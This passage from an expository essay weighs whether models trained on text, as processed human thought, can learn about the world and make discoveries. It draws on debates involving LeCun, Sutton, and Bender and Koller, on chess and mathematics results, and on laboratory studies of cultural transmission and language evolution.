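Some of the disagreement between text and vision models may be permanent. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) collected pictures for 15,455 analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Some relations, such as being a capital city, are hard to show in a photograph. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the data and that scale alone won't remove it.

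The surviving evidence supports part of the equal-modality view. Networks can learn many of the broad categories that people have words for without reading those words. It is less clear that they learn them from the world alone, since people chose what to photograph and upload. Koepke and colleagues also say that this much agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

Even full convergence wouldn't settle whether text is just one kind of data among several. Huh and colleagues suggest that a pixel should be worth some number of words for training, but they don't give the number. If a word were worth a million pixels, both kinds of data could lead to the same result, and text would still be a far better way to reach it. Koepke and colleagues note that supporters of learning from language alone cite the convergence hypothesis for roughly this reason.

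### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that text is too scarce and carries too little information to teach a machine how the world works. He compares a language model's training text with what a child sees by the age of four. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records the inputs to one version of the calculation:

- The text is 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
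- The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
- Each eye sends signals along a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes per second per fibre, two eyes deliver 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes in four years.

The child has seen about 58 times as many bytes as the text contains, which LeCun rounded to 50. But two of the inputs look wrong. A token covers about four characters, so the text is nearer 4 × 10¹³ bytes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate, scaled up from guinea pig recordings, that a human retina transmits about 10⁷ bits per second. That is 10 bits per second per fibre, where LeCun assumed 10 bytes. With both changes, the child has seen 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, 3.6 times as many as the text contains.

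LeCun's claim has also become more modest. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that the child has seen about the same amount. Counting in tokens reverses the order and puts text ahead. At the rate assumed earlier for a child's vision, four years come to 15 billion tokens, and the 10 trillion tokens of text are nearly 700 times as many.

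LeCun's argument doesn't really depend on a child taking in far more data than a language model. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens, while the child needs four years to learn how objects fall, break and spill. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a model can only learn to predict one part of a recording from another if the two are related.

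The usual reply is that most of those bytes never affect anything the child does. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates that about a billion bits per second reach the senses, while speech carries about 39, reading 28 to 45, and human behaviour as a whole about 10. At 10 bits per second, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes, and the training text is more than 500,000 times larger.

This reply claims too much, because a child's visual system may learn from far more than the child could express at the rate people act. Neither calculation measures what a learner can extract from the data, though epiplexity is meant to. Children born blind are a better objection to LeCun. They receive no visual data, and Xie and Alanwar cite a rough estimate from the 1980s that touch delivers a tenth as much data as vision, and hearing a hundredth. Yet blind children learn to talk and reason, so general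 intelligence can't depend on the volume of visual data. It may still depend on raw data of some kind, since blind children handle things all day.

The rates also indicate how much people leave out. If a speaker takes in a billion bits per second and produces 39, about 26 million bits go in for every one that comes out. The discarded bits mostly get in the way of learning which two quantities matter when water boils, but they contain most of what a learner needs to pour from a full kettle without scalding anyone.

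### Predicting features instead of pixels

Supporters of the equal-modality view have to explain why models have learned less from video than from text if video contains so much. Yang and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers had underused video. They thought it could serve as a common format for many tasks, as text does, with one model acting as planner, agent or simulator depending on what it generates. They considered these abilities plausibly achievable with more work on video generation.

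LeCun thinks generating video is the wrong objective, because a model that must predict every pixel will blur the curls of steam or waste capacity on them. His alternative is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, f, turns what the model has seen so far, x, into a list of abstract features. A second network, P, uses them to predict the features of what comes next, y. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual features:

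loss = ‖P(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

If f keeps the position of the lid and drops the curls of steam, P can predict when the lid will rattle without the model having to draw the steam. However, if f gives every input the same features, the loss is zero and the model has learned nothing, so developers add a mechanism to prevent this.

JEPA is an attempt to automate the selection that writers do for a language model. It is a more convincing solution to wasting capacity on irrelevant detail than to blurry predictions, which diffusion models already avoid. But JEPA favours what is predictable, whereas people write about what matters to them. In a video of someone cooking, the pattern on the kitchen tiles is easy to predict from one frame to the next. Whether the cook is about to burn a hand is much harder to predict and much more important. A network could therefore discard unpredictable details, such as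 the movement of steam, and still keep irrelevant ones, such as the tiles.

The claim that video only needs more computation is hard to refute, because its supporters can respond to any disappointing result by asking for a larger model. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how much computation a model should need to gain a particular ability, such as solving analogies after training on uncaptioned video.

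## The view that learning from written thought is a limit

People who see learning from written thought as a limit accept that text is processed human thought, and they think this is its flaw. They argue that a model that learns from other people's conclusions can repeat them but can't check them against anything. People who want machines to learn from pixels complain instead that text contains too little of the world.

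### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that language models learn from examples of a situation and what a person did in it, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

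Suppose a learner on a mountain expects water to boil at 100°C, reads 87°C on the thermometer, and corrects its expectation. A language model that gives the wrong temperature in a conversation doesn't observe the water, so it gets no such correction. Patel objected that training does correct the model this way, since it predicts a token, sees the real one and adjusts. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

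Text provides a ground truth only about what was written. If a page wrongly gives the boiling point at base camp as 95°C, predicting 95 lowers the model's loss.

Sutton goes further and denies that text is a good place to start. He argues that prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, and that nothing in a language model's training defines what the truth is. This seems too strong, because developers can later add a test, such as a thermometer or a program that checks proofs, and the model can then use it to test the guesses it learned from text. Sutton's other reason is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that simpler methods that improve with more computation keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. He conceded to Patel that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it. He has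 since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Sutton has made a milder version of the case with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from that data. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments. Unless a model can also test ideas against the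 world, Silver and Sutton expect it to become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

### Libraries, markets and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, take a more appreciative view of what models do with text, comparing large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which anyone can use without knowing the details. A large model similarly gives people a usable but incomplete summary of what other people have written. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. On his blog, Shalizi (2025), a co-author, calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

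On this account, discovery still depends on people, who can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and choose new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated, and that scaling won't turn a large model into an innovator. They don't rule out artificial systems that could innovate, but they consider existing attempts, such as those in robotics, very far from human abilities. Farrell and Shalizi took the same position a year later in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

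The account predicts that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in new ones. But Farrell and colleagues think that large models could find patterns in human writing that no individual can see. A model that works out the boiling rule from a thousand travel pages has done more than retrieve information, although it still depends on the readings people took.

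The Gradient applies the objection to concepts. People spent hundreds of thousands of years refining their concepts and handing them on, and models train only on the result. So a model that learns "boiling" or "altitude" may not learn how to form such concepts. Lupyan and colleagues praised vocabulary for sparing learners that work. Whether a model still needs the skill depends on how often it helps predict text. Writers sometimes coin terms and explain them, but they use existing words far more often, so the training signal for inventing concepts is probably weak.

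### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means, let alone discover anything. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things people intend to communicate. M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i, and understanding e means recovering i. Most intentions concern something outside language. "Open the window!" is about a window. A text corpus contains only the first half of each pair, so in Bender and Koller's view a model has nothing from which to learn the second.

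Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way when A wrote about ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a stick is, and they say that listening for longer wouldn't have changed this.

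Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. In one reply, a survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", got answers such as seven and ten, and argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model. This soon proved wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the same year as the paper and also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost without error. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against the argument. Unlike the octopus, which had overheard only two people, they were trained on thousands of accounts of bear attacks, and some of these may contain the answer.

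Xie and Alanwar collect the main philosophical replies. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to one another, in which case text could teach a lot of it. Søgaard thinks that even the link from words to things is probably learnable, because patterns of co-occurrence are similar across languages and modalities. His reply depends on a kind of agreement between vision and language models, which Koepke and colleagues found to be only coarse. Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent enough, roughly in the sense that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. They also proved that the task can become impossible for any computer if the value depends on context, as with "it boils at 87 here".

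A second thought experiment in the same paper is more relevant to internet text. Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never sees a program run. They say it couldn't learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that these could teach some meaning, but only to a learner whose developer had equipped it to recognise them.

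That last condition looks unnecessary. Suppose a test checks that boiling_point returns 90 when given 3,000 metres. The reliable way to predict the "90" is to work out what the function does, and a model can do this without being told that it is reading a test. The same is true of error messages beneath the commands that caused them, and of the labels people leave on photographs and in forum threads. In text of this kind, people have already recorded which words go with which situations, so it isn't quite "form alone".

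How far models take the opportunity is less certain. In one experiment that The Gradient discusses, researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. The network had recovered the board from the moves. But it also relied on shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty unless it was played before another. The list of moves also fully determines an Othello board, while any description of a kitchen leaves something out.

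### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Sutton contrasts predicting what a person would say with predicting what will happen. The contrast breaks down when the person is reporting what happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the cleverest person who wrote any of it had, because writers often know things that the predictor has to work out. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", someone only has to multiply 89 by 97, but to predict the 89, a model has to factor 8633. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying would still be easy, but no existing computer could do the factoring.

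In a more ordinary case, scientists copy numbers from their instruments into the results section of a paper. To predict those numbers from the description of the experiment, a model has to predict how the experiment would turn out, which Sutton says language models cannot do.

So the training task is not capped at human ability. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what perfect prediction would require, and real models fall well short of that. If a number is very hard to predict, a model loses little by spreading its probability over many answers and improving on easier tokens instead. The long list of primes keeps adding to the loss, but the model learns nothing from it. Whether models in practice surpass the people who wrote their training data has to be tested by experiment.

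### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tried this with chess. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models never played during training, and their only information about which moves were good came from how people played. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

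The improvement came from averaging out people's mistakes. Trained on many players, the model learns roughly the average of their habits, so p(m) is the share of them who would play move m in a given position. Suppose that 40% would find the right move and the other 60% would scatter over twelve different mistakes, 5% each. A model that copies these proportions plays like the average player and goes wrong 60% of the time. But whoever runs the model can sharpen its choices with a setting called temperature, τ:

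p_τ(m) ∝ p(m)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 they are squared and rescaled, which raises the probability of the right move from 40% to 84%. As τ approaches zero, the model always plays the move most popular among the players, as if they had voted. This helps because the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a small number of positions where the vote made a large difference.

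Voting can't help when most people make the same mistake. If the 60% all preferred one bad move, lowering the temperature would make the model play it every time. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also played better than those players, but the one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly do so, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the games.

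The experiment refutes the simple claim that an imitator can't be better than the people it imitates. It is weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton's argument, which concerns errors that a whole society shares. If every writer in a corpus blamed the cold for how slowly lentils cook in La Paz, a vote would only make the model more confident in that error. A rating of 1,500 is also modest, since Lichess gives it to every new player. Google DeepMind trained AlphaZero without any human games, and it became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton credit it with strategies that changed how people play.

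### Models that stop at 1930

One could test the echo-chamber argument directly by training a model only on old text and seeing whether it reaches ideas that came later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested ending the training text at 1911 and checking whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Researchers have started to build such models, though none is close to passing that test. Ranke-4B, from a group at the University of Zurich, has 4 billion parameters, and the training text for its earliest version ends in 1913. The group built it mainly to study how people of the period thought. *talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its developers showed it a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked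 it for new programs. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web, but it wrote some very short programs correctly. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

That is a small feat of generalisation from text that predates programming, not a discovery. Neither group claims that its model has anticipated a major scientific result, but this is weak evidence of a limit so far because the models are small and the surviving text is limited. A success would also be hard to interpret. Later material gets into old collections through modern introductions and wrong dates, and an examiner who knows the answer can steer the model towards it. By 1911 Einstein had also published the idea that gravity bends light, so a model that completed general relativity would have started with a good deal of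 processed thought.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Models have gone furthest beyond what most people can do in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The people who set these problems already knew the answers, so the score is evidence of great skill but not of discovery.

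New results would be better evidence against a ceiling. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, for one class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and by 7 October outside mathematicians had had about a day to examine the manuscripts.

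If even a modest share of the results holds up, systems that began with human text can produce mathematics that no human text contained. This doesn't show that they learned to do so from text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a checker rewards correct answers, and we can't tell from the Tier 4 score or the number of manuscripts how much each stage contributed. Sutskever has said that companies use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) he was going by what people say on Twitter. Silver and Sutton give firmer figures for an earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

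That ratio understates what people contributed. They also wrote many of the problems that AlphaProof practised on, which a language model translated into formal language. And a learner needs some successes before a reward can teach it anything. If a proof has 50 steps, with 1,000 options at each step and only one of them right, a program that chooses at random will succeed once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts. A model trained on enough mathematics to choose correctly 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200, which is often enough for it to learn from the checker's results. This is close to Patel's argument to Sutton that imitation provides the starting point and the model learns the rest from experience. In mathematics, his argument has held up well.

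Sutton can reply that mathematics is an easier case than the physical world. He told Patel that finding a proof is more like planning, because the consequences follow from the assumptions by computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. A proof checker can test a hundred million attempted proofs by computation alone, but someone has to cook lentils in a village nobody has written about to learn how long they take there.

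## Whether language stores what earlier generations worked out

Both the processed-text view and the limits view assume that language holds the results of earlier people's thinking. Psychologists and anthropologists test versions of this assumption by having people teach each other things in a laboratory and measuring how much they learn.

### The ratchet effect

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that grow over generations because each learner starts from what earlier ones found. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn only one way. Someone improves a technique, others copy it well enough for the improvement to survive, and the next inventor builds on it.

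On this account, people owe much of their ability to what they learn from earlier generations. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticise the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that innovation comes from the raw processing power of individual minds. They attribute more of it to what people learn from one another.

The ratchet depends heavily on accurate copying. Suppose each generation invents one new step for cooking at altitude and keeps a share f of the steps it inherited. If one generation knows K steps, the next knows fK + 1, and the total eventually settles at

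K = 1 / (1 − f)

If each generation invents one new step and keeps 90% of the steps it inherits, the total levels off at 10. Keeping 99% raises that total to 100, even though the inventors are no cleverer.

Small groups can accumulate improvements in a laboratory. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes experiments by Caldwell and Millen in which groups of four built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The towers got taller as newcomers gradually replaced the original members. In a later experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, with harder tasks such as tying complex knots, groups improved much more when each newcomer could learn from five people instead of one.

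### Teaching with and without speech

If language makes copying more accurate, it should raise f. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested this with one of the oldest known technologies. In the experiment, 184 students struck lumps of flint with a granite hammerstone to make sharp flakes, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. Each student had a five-minute lesson, made as many good flakes as possible from one lump, and then taught the next student in a chain. A trained experimenter taught the first.

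There were five kinds of lesson, each of which allowed everything in the one before. These are the estimates for the first student in a chain:

| What the lesson added | Total flake quality | Usable flakes | Chance of a usable flake per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes to examine | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4% |
| Slower movements and help with grip | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6% |
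| Gestures | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7% |
| Speech | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

Watching an expert helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the strike is too fast for a beginner to see what matters. Students who could also talk to their tutor did best. Morgan and colleagues think labels helped by dividing the task into parts. One such label is "platform angle", the angle of the edge that the hammerstone strikes. A student who has learned the label can also use it to teach someone else.

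But by the fifth student in a chain, the benefit of teaching had largely disappeared. Students soon stopped passing on correct advice about the platform angle, while advice about the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the short lessons and expect that periods of practice would have preserved more. They also concede that the five conditions might have converged if the lessons had been longer. The experiment therefore shows that speech makes this skill quicker to pass on, but not that it lets the skill accumulate. A written manual might have slowed the loss, since the fifth student could have read the first tutor's words, but they didn't test one.

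Speech isn't always necessary either. Morgan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people improved paper planes over generations with only simple ways of learning from each other. They suggest teaching added little because the task was easy.

Their spoken lessons also included gestures and a demonstration, which a page of text can't provide. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested speech on its own in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*. Students who learned to make stone tools from speech alone did worse, and were less satisfied with the teaching, than those who learned from gestures alone or from gestures and speech together. For this skill, words work best when they accompany something the learner can see.

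Words alone are more effective when the thing to learn is a rule. In a 2019 experiment, Sahil Chopra, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman had one person learn a category from examples and describe it to a second person, who hadn't seen the examples. The second person's accuracy on new cases was close to the first's. The second person was in the same position as someone who reads the kettle sentence without having taken any measurements. But the experiment covered only one step of transmission, and the categories were simple enough to describe in a few sentences.

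### Choosing whom to learn from

Accurate copying is of little use if people copy a poor method. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, with 3,450 participants in 20 populations of 12 generations each. According to the description Bownds (2022) quotes on his blog, participants saw six images that had a hidden order. They could compare two images at a time, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for finding the order with fewer comparisons.

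This is a sorting problem, which programmers study. Comparing every pair of the six images takes 15 comparisons. No method can guarantee success with fewer than ten, because six images have 720 possible orders and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512. A good method saves a lot of work but is harder to discover and explain.

Participants discovered several known sorting algorithms. In populations where learners could choose whom to learn from, the complex algorithms survived. Without that choice, they often died out, and people settled on methods that performed worse but were easy to pass on. To survive, rare discoveries therefore need learners who can both copy accurately and recognise a good teacher. Writing should help with this, because a reader can choose a teacher who lives far away or died long ago. But readers can still choose badly, and an explanation may spread because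 it is easy to repeat.

### Languages that become easier to learn

People also inherit language itself, and passing it on changes it. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked people to learn an "alien" language with a word for each of 27 pictures. The pictures showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, which moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first learner's words were random strings of syllables. Each learner studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then named all 27. Those answers became the language for the next learner, who studied a new selection of 14.

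Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten learners. They scored how much each learner's words differed from the previous learner's, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. This error fell by an average of 0.75 over a chain. Some later learners reproduced the whole language perfectly after studying only half of it.

They could do this because the languages had become simpler, with between two and five words instead of 27. In one chain, anything that moved horizontally was "tuge", anything that spiralled was "poi", and the words for bouncing objects depended on the objects' shape. Nobody had planned this simplification. The learners thought they were copying the aliens' words, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures. One learner concluded that colour wasn't important to the aliens.

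A language with two words is easy to learn but nearly useless. Kirby and colleagues ran a second experiment with one change. If a word had come to name several pictures, the next learner saw it with only one of them. The error fell again, by 0.43, but the final languages kept between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, the words came to consist of separate parts for colour, shape and movement, a property linguists call compositionality. It allows someone who has learned the words for a red square and a blue circle to name a red circle correctly, and more generally to express new thoughts in words they already know.

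*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the artificial filter with conversation. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the design. Pairs of people learned words for pictures of three shapes in four textures, then used them to tell each other which picture to pick. When a new pair took over at each generation, the words developed one part for the shape and another for the texture, but when the same pair continued throughout, the original random words hardly changed. Kirby and colleagues concluded that learning favours simple languages, communication favours languages with enough distinctions, and compositional languages arise under both pressures.

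In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) challenged the idea that compositional structure requires new learners. They had groups of four people talk in changing pairs about a growing set of things, and the groups' languages became compositional without any newcomers. Remembering several partners' unrelated words for more and more things is hard, so people started to use a system. Limited memory seems to be the common cause, since neither a newcomer nor someone with many partners and many things to talk about has enough time to learn arbitrary words.

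The people in all these experiments already spoke compositional languages, and they may have just recreated what they knew. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) addressed this with simulated learners that had no previous language. The learners chose among 256 tiny languages and had a built-in preference for simple ones. With learning alone, languages in which one word meant everything became dominant. When the same two learners kept communicating, arbitrary words survived. Compositional languages became dominant when new learners arrived and also had to communicate. This is a reasonable reply, but the result depends on a preference that the programmers chose.

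The languages in these chains gained structure, but no participant discovered anything about the world, and in the first experiment the languages became less informative. Still, the results suggest why text might be unusually easy to learn from, regardless of what its writers knew. Every human language has passed through many generations of learners who heard only part of it and tended to lose whatever they couldn't reconstruct. Kirby writes that a learner can therefore expect "the best of all possible worlds for learning". No comparable process has made the movement of steam easier to predict. Languages adapted to human learners, but Kirby argues that a preference for simplicity is probably common to any reasonable learning system.

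### How well colour words summarise colours

People can see far more shades than their language has common words for, so a vocabulary has to group them. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed a way to measure how efficiently it does this. On their account, an efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

- U is the actual shade.
- M is the speaker's idea of the shade, which is slightly imprecise.
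- W is the word that the speaker uses.
- I(M;W) is the amount of information, in bits, that the word carries about the speaker's idea. This is the cost, because a vocabulary with more distinctions takes more effort to learn and use.
- I(W;U) is the amount of information that the word gives a listener about the actual shade.
- β is the value of a bit of accuracy compared with a bit of cost.

Suppose there are four equally common shades: light blue, dark blue, light green and dark green. Speakers never confuse blue with green, but 20% of the time they mistake a light shade for a dark one of the same colour, or the reverse. One language divides the shades into "blue" and "green", and another divides them into "light" and "dark".

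In both languages, the two words are equally common and carry one bit about the speaker's idea, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The listener benefits much more from the first language. "Blue" rules out both greens with certainty, so it gives the listener a full bit about the actual shade. "Light" is wrong one time in five, which reduces its value to

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

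With β = 2, the scores are as follows, and lower is better:

| Vocabulary | Cost, I(M;W) | Accuracy, I(W;U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for every shade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue" and "green" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 |

The best choice is "blue" and "green." Four words would be better only if β were above about 3.6, because the extra words require a full extra bit but give the listener only 0.28 bits more. If β were below 1, one word for everything would be better.

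Xie and Alanwar report that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages are near the optimum on this measure. They cite similar results for the names of animals and containers, for pronouns, and for grammatical markers of number and tense.

This is good evidence that ordinary words are efficient summaries, as one would expect if generations of speakers had gradually adjusted them. It is weaker evidence that the words contain discoveries. People everywhere have similar eyes, so different societies could arrive at good colour words without building much on earlier work. A good grouping of shades also contains much less knowledge than a fact about boiling water, though efficient words do make such facts shorter to state.

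### Number words

Exact numbers are a better example of something that people have to inherit. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed, and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesigns. They lived among people who counted, had jobs and handled money. Yet for sets of more than three objects, they often held up the wrong number of fingers and couldn't reliably lay out a matching set.

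A list of number words contains a procedure as well as labels, because each word means exactly one more than the word before it. A child who has learned the procedure knows what "87" means without having seen 87 objects together. However, the Nicaraguan adults lacked a whole language, so the study doesn't show how much of their difficulty came from lacking number words in particular.

### Whether people think in language

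Researchers disagree about whether language does more than carry finished thoughts between people. In *Nature* in 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is primarily a tool for communication. Part of their case comes from brain scans. According to a summary by Lupyan and colleagues, who disagree with the conclusion, hearing or reading sentences activates a network of brain regions that isn't activated by nonverbal tasks, including those about numbers, actions and other people's thoughts.

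Aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury, provides a more direct test. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people are thinking. If language were the medium of thought, they shouldn't be able to.

Lupyan and colleagues reply that other studies of aphasia found problems with reasoning, even in tasks without words. Some patients had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires attending to one property and ignoring the rest. But a stroke that impairs language can also damage nearby regions, so poor reasoning in a patient with aphasia may have another cause. Good reasoning in someone with almost no language is harder to explain away, so the preserved abilities are stronger evidence about adults than the impaired ones.

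They are much weaker evidence about how adults acquired those abilities. Someone who learned long division from a textbook can still do it after losing the book. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which deaf children who hadn't encountered a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's thoughts. Adults with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty understanding other people's thoughts. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language matters most while people are first learning about other minds, because we usually learn what others think when they tell us.

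Similar evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at a school created a new sign language within two cohorts. Xie and Alanwar report that adults who had learned only its early form as children did worse on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict the actions of a person who is mistaken. None of this evidence fully isolates the effect of language, because a child without a conventional language also misses years of conversation and teaching, which may matter more than the words.

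Experimenters can't deprive children of language, but they can interfere with an adult's use of it for a few minutes, for example by having the person repeat syllables or remember digits. Lupyan and colleagues report that this verbal interference makes it harder to learn rules and to attend to a single property. It can also affect perception. Russian has separate words for two blues that English groups together, and Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which Russian speakers told those blues apart faster, but lost this advantage while doing a verbal task. These effects suggest that adults sometimes use words when they think or look at things, but they don't show that adults need words to do so.

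Text could hold earlier people's abstractions under either account. Suppose the climber works out the boiling rule entirely in images. To tell a friend, who can't see those images, she still has to pick out altitude and boiling temperature and say how they are related. Her sentence contains the same rule whether or not she used words to find it. Lupyan and colleagues can add that she might not have singled out those two quantities if nobody had taught her the words for them.

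The accounts differ more about how a written explanation relates to the thinking behind it. If thinking happens outside language, the writer composes the explanation afterwards and may leave out steps or put them in a neater order. If people partly think in words, some writing may be closer to a transcript of their thinking.

### What is hard to put into words

Xie and Alanwar also question the idea that language stores anything by itself. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The number is short because the content is in the listener's head, and that content may vary between listeners. In one study they cite, researchers found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that everyone else meant the same thing. Such differences hardly matter for a sentence about boiling points,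 but they matter more for words such as "fair" or "gently".

Some knowledge is never put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that a person can use but can't fully put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. For example, most people recognise a friend immediately but couldn't describe her well enough for a stranger to find her in a crowd. Xie and Alanwar note that describing a face even makes it harder to recognise afterwards, although the size of the effect depends on when the description takes place.

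Skills are similar. Morgan and colleagues cite evidence that learning to control precisely how flint breaks can take decades. They also describe an experiment by Putt, Woods and Franciscus on making a more advanced kind of stone tool. Students who received spoken instruction reproduced the instructor's technique more accurately than students who learned without speech, but they lacked the skill to carry it out well, which takes practice.

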